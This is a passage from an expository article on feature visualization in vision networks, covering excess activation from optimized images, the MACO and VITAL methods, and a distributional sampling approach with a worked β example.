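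Proponents of the method never claimed that an optimized image is enough. *Feature Visualization* warns that the technique alone will never give "a completely satisfactory understanding", and Olah and colleagues recommend using it alongside dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues advise using optimized images to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them. Combining optimized images with photographs may not add much, though, since five photographs and four optimized images together were no more useful in the occlusion experiment than nine of either kind. The work on curve detectors relied on other tests as well.

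### Activations beyond the range of photographs

Optimization can also push a unit's activations far beyond the range that photographs produce. The optimized image then shows how the unit behaves at activation levels it never reaches in practice.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, measured an example of this. TRIBE v2 is a network from Meta that predicts brain scans from the activations of a vision transformer trained on video. They optimized still images to raise the predicted activity of one brain area while keeping the average elsewhere low. For an area known to respond to faces, the predictions were as follows, on a scale where zero is roughly the average:

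| Image | Predicted activity of the face area |
|---|---|
| random noise | −0.020 |
| line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image produced about four times as much predicted activity as the photograph. Predicted activity rose 0.100 above the noise level for the photograph and 0.359 for the optimized image, so more than 70% of the optimized image's rise was beyond the photograph's level. The comparison involves only one photograph, and another face might score higher. The activity was also only predicted, since nobody showed the image to a person in a scanner. However, Geirhos and colleagues observed a similarly large gap in a ResNet-50, so the problem isn't unique to this system.

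The optimized images contained eyes, noses and mouths, which is good evidence that TRIBE v2 associates the area with faces. It is less clear whether the excess activity comes from exaggerated facial features, textures that mean nothing to people, or both. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the activity rose only slightly, to 0.343, but fine coloured texture covered the face. They think this texture contributes to the activity for reasons unrelated to faces.

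They also ran each search from five random starting points and found that the image with the highest activity wasn't clearly the most face-like, so they recommend choosing examples by eye rather than by activation. Choosing by eye gives better illustrations but weaker evidence, because a person who expects faces will tend to select faces. In their overview of the results, they replaced one of the face-area images with the clearest face their program had produced.

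Maximization can also produce an image that activates a different target more strongly than the intended one. The image optimized for visual area V3 produced more predicted activity in neighbouring V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179), which a viewer could not have known from the image and its label alone.

### Constraining the amplitudes

Several methods published since 2023 are designed to keep optimized images closer to photographs. This could make the images better at predicting how a unit responds to photographs. But an image can also look natural because the method has added natural-looking detail, or removed something unnatural that the unit responds to.

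*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the Fourier basis used in *Feature Visualization*, which slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't cap their strength. Fel and colleagues found that for a vision transformer, the fine waves still became much stronger than in photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes the amplitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet, so the search can change only the phases, which determine where the crests of the waves lie. The images can still contain recognizable objects because people recognize an image mainly by its phases.

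MACO was tested by generating class images for two vision transformers and a ResNet. Other networks recognized these images far more often than images made with the older Fourier method. For the ResNet, six other classifiers named the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier images. At least part of what the MACO images show is therefore common to many networks.

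They also repeated the occlusion task with 174 people and the output units of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO images chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw the older images, who did not differ significantly from those who saw none. The MACO images therefore improved prediction, but output units are a special case, because a viewer who recognizes a shark can guess that covering the shark will matter more than covering the water. Giving people the name of the class might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

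In another test, Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise that MACO applies during the search. The class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, while the images moved further from photographs of the class. They conclude that plausible images don't necessarily maximize the score and warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on unnatural features, an accurate image of them may have to look unnatural.

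Fixed amplitudes can also hide natural properties, such as the regular spacing of a brick wall. MACO can produce bricks in part of the image by arranging the phases, but it can't produce a whole image with the amplitudes of a brick wall.

### Matching the activations of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace maximization with a search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs. To visualize a class, they use random photographs of that class as references, and to visualize a unit inside the network, they use the image patches that activate it most.

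The loss comes from research on style transfer. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 5, 0, 2 and 1 in the current image, and 1, 3, 0 and 1 in the reference. The program pairs the values by rank, largest with largest and so on. The targets for the four positions are then 3, 0, 1 and 1, and the loss is the average squared difference from them. Like a Gram matrix, this loss ignores where things are in the reference photograph. It compares all of a channel's values instead of sums of products, but doesn't record which channels are active together, as a Gram matrix does.

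VITAL largely prevents excess activation because its loss increases when a response rises far above the reference value. The loss also discourages repetition of one pattern, which would produce too many high values. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on two older convolutional networks, the newer ConvNeXt and two large vision transformers. They report that its images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods, including in a study with people. They acknowledge that it still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, as expected from a loss that ignores position.

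The drawback is that the image now depends directly on what the reference photographs contain. The arms in Google's optimized dumbbells had to come from the network, but a VITAL image for "dumbbell" could contain an arm because arms appear in the photographs and activate some channels, even if the class score doesn't depend on them.

Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for units inside the network. For example, many references for a unit that detects a bird's beak may have grass in the background. They therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit before matching the distributions. This removed irrelevant background in their example of a unit that detects ears. But the image's reliability then depends on the estimate, which comes from a separate method with its own assumptions.

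VITAL would probably score well on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of activations, because it directly optimizes for similarity to photographs in several layers. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence than the same score from a method that had not optimized something so similar to what the comparison measures.

### Sampling many images

A single image may be the wrong thing to look for, because the image that maximizes an objective can be unlike the images that typically score well. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has around 60 heads. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a distribution of images. They raise this objection against maximization methods in general, including MACO and VITAL, although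 it applies less directly to VITAL.

Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. They look for the distribution q that stays as close to p as possible while its average activation reaches a chosen level. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing distributions. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β depends on the chosen level. At β = 0 the result is simply natural images, and a larger β gives more weight to images with strong activations.

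A made-up case with three kinds of image shows what β does:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary photographs | 1 | 99% | 64% | almost 0% |
| photographs with the feature | 5 | 1% | 36% | 0.1% |
| meaningless patterns | 20 | one in a trillion | 0.01% | 99.9% |

At β = 1, samples often show the feature and almost never show meaningless patterns. At β = 2, the meaningless patterns dominate because their activation outweighs their rarity. The method still has to balance natural images against strong activation, but a single number, β, sets that balance, and the researcher can report and vary it.

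Zhou and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its images activate the feature strongly, and interpretable if they stay close to natural images. By these definitions, making the images more natural generally makes them less faithful. Their method gives the most natural distribution for a given average activation. In a two-dimensional toy problem, this distribution was closer to the original than the one produced by keeping only examples above a threshold, at a distance of 0.31 rather than 0.42 for the same average activation. This confirms the theory but doesn't show that people can predict a feature's behaviour better from the method's samples.

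The experiments on real images used features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a large vision network. A diffusion model stood in for p, and the feature's activation guided its denoising. This method has the same problem as other learned generators, because an arm next to a sampled dumbbell could come from either DINOv3 or the diffusion model.

With many samples, one could measure the share of dumbbells that have arms at several values of β. If that share rose with β, this would suggest that arms, or something that usually appears with them, raise the activation. If it stayed the same, the arms would more likely come from the diffusion model.
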